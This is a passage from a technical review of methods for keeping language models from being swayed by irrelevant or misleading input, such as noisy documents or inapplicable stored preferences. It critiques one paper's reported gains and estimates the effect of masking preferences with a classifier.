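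The risk therefore seems real but at least partly avoidable if a model is rewarded for finding what is useful. The size of the benefit is less certain. The paper reports that Qwen3-4B gains 55% on average with random documents, but the 11 scores it lists imply a gain of about 25%. It also concludes that the method has no trade-off on clean inputs, but its main results for the trained models cover only inputs with added noise. A direct test would compare the models' scores before and after training when they are given only useful documents.

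Of the five studies, this one's training method is the most similar to ENP. The model writes down what is reliable before it answers, and the reward depends on a reference text that serves as a feature annotation. But the model still sees the rest of the input, so the distractor can affect its answer.

### Masks without a list of features

A stored preference is one of the few cues here that a system could mask in ENP's sense, by deleting it from the prompt whenever a classifier decides that it doesn't apply. The PairPref figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. With the memories, GPT-6 Astra's written answers scored 78.3 out of 100 for use of the preference where it applied and 67.4 where it didn't. Without them, both scores were about 11. Suppose the system kept the memories in 87.9% of the first kind of situation and 25.2% of the second, as the classifier would. The scores would then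 be about

$$0.879\times78.3+0.121\times11.4\approx70,\qquad 0.252\times67.4+0.748\times11.3\approx25.$$

Misuse would fall by more than 40 points, and appropriate use would fall by about 8. These estimates assume that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and that deleting the preference alone works as well as deleting all the memories. Lu and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, with a separate decision about whether the preference applies before the model writes its answer, but they don't report running one.

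Deleting the other cues works less well. A source's record should affect how much weight its report gets, and deleting the record would make a good source and a poor one look alike. The objects in a living room may mislead a model about the remote control but still show where to look for it. When the diners share a bowl, the best answer may be a milder version of what the user likes, but a yes-or-no mask can only keep or delete the user's preference.

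Someone would also have to define the features. GPT-4o could write masks for a robot arm because the robot's state was a list of 19 numbers with known meanings. In a patient's record, a mistaken diagnosis can pass from one note to the next until it reads like established history. A system would have to recognise every sentence that repeats the diagnosis as the same claim before it could decide whether to hide that claim.
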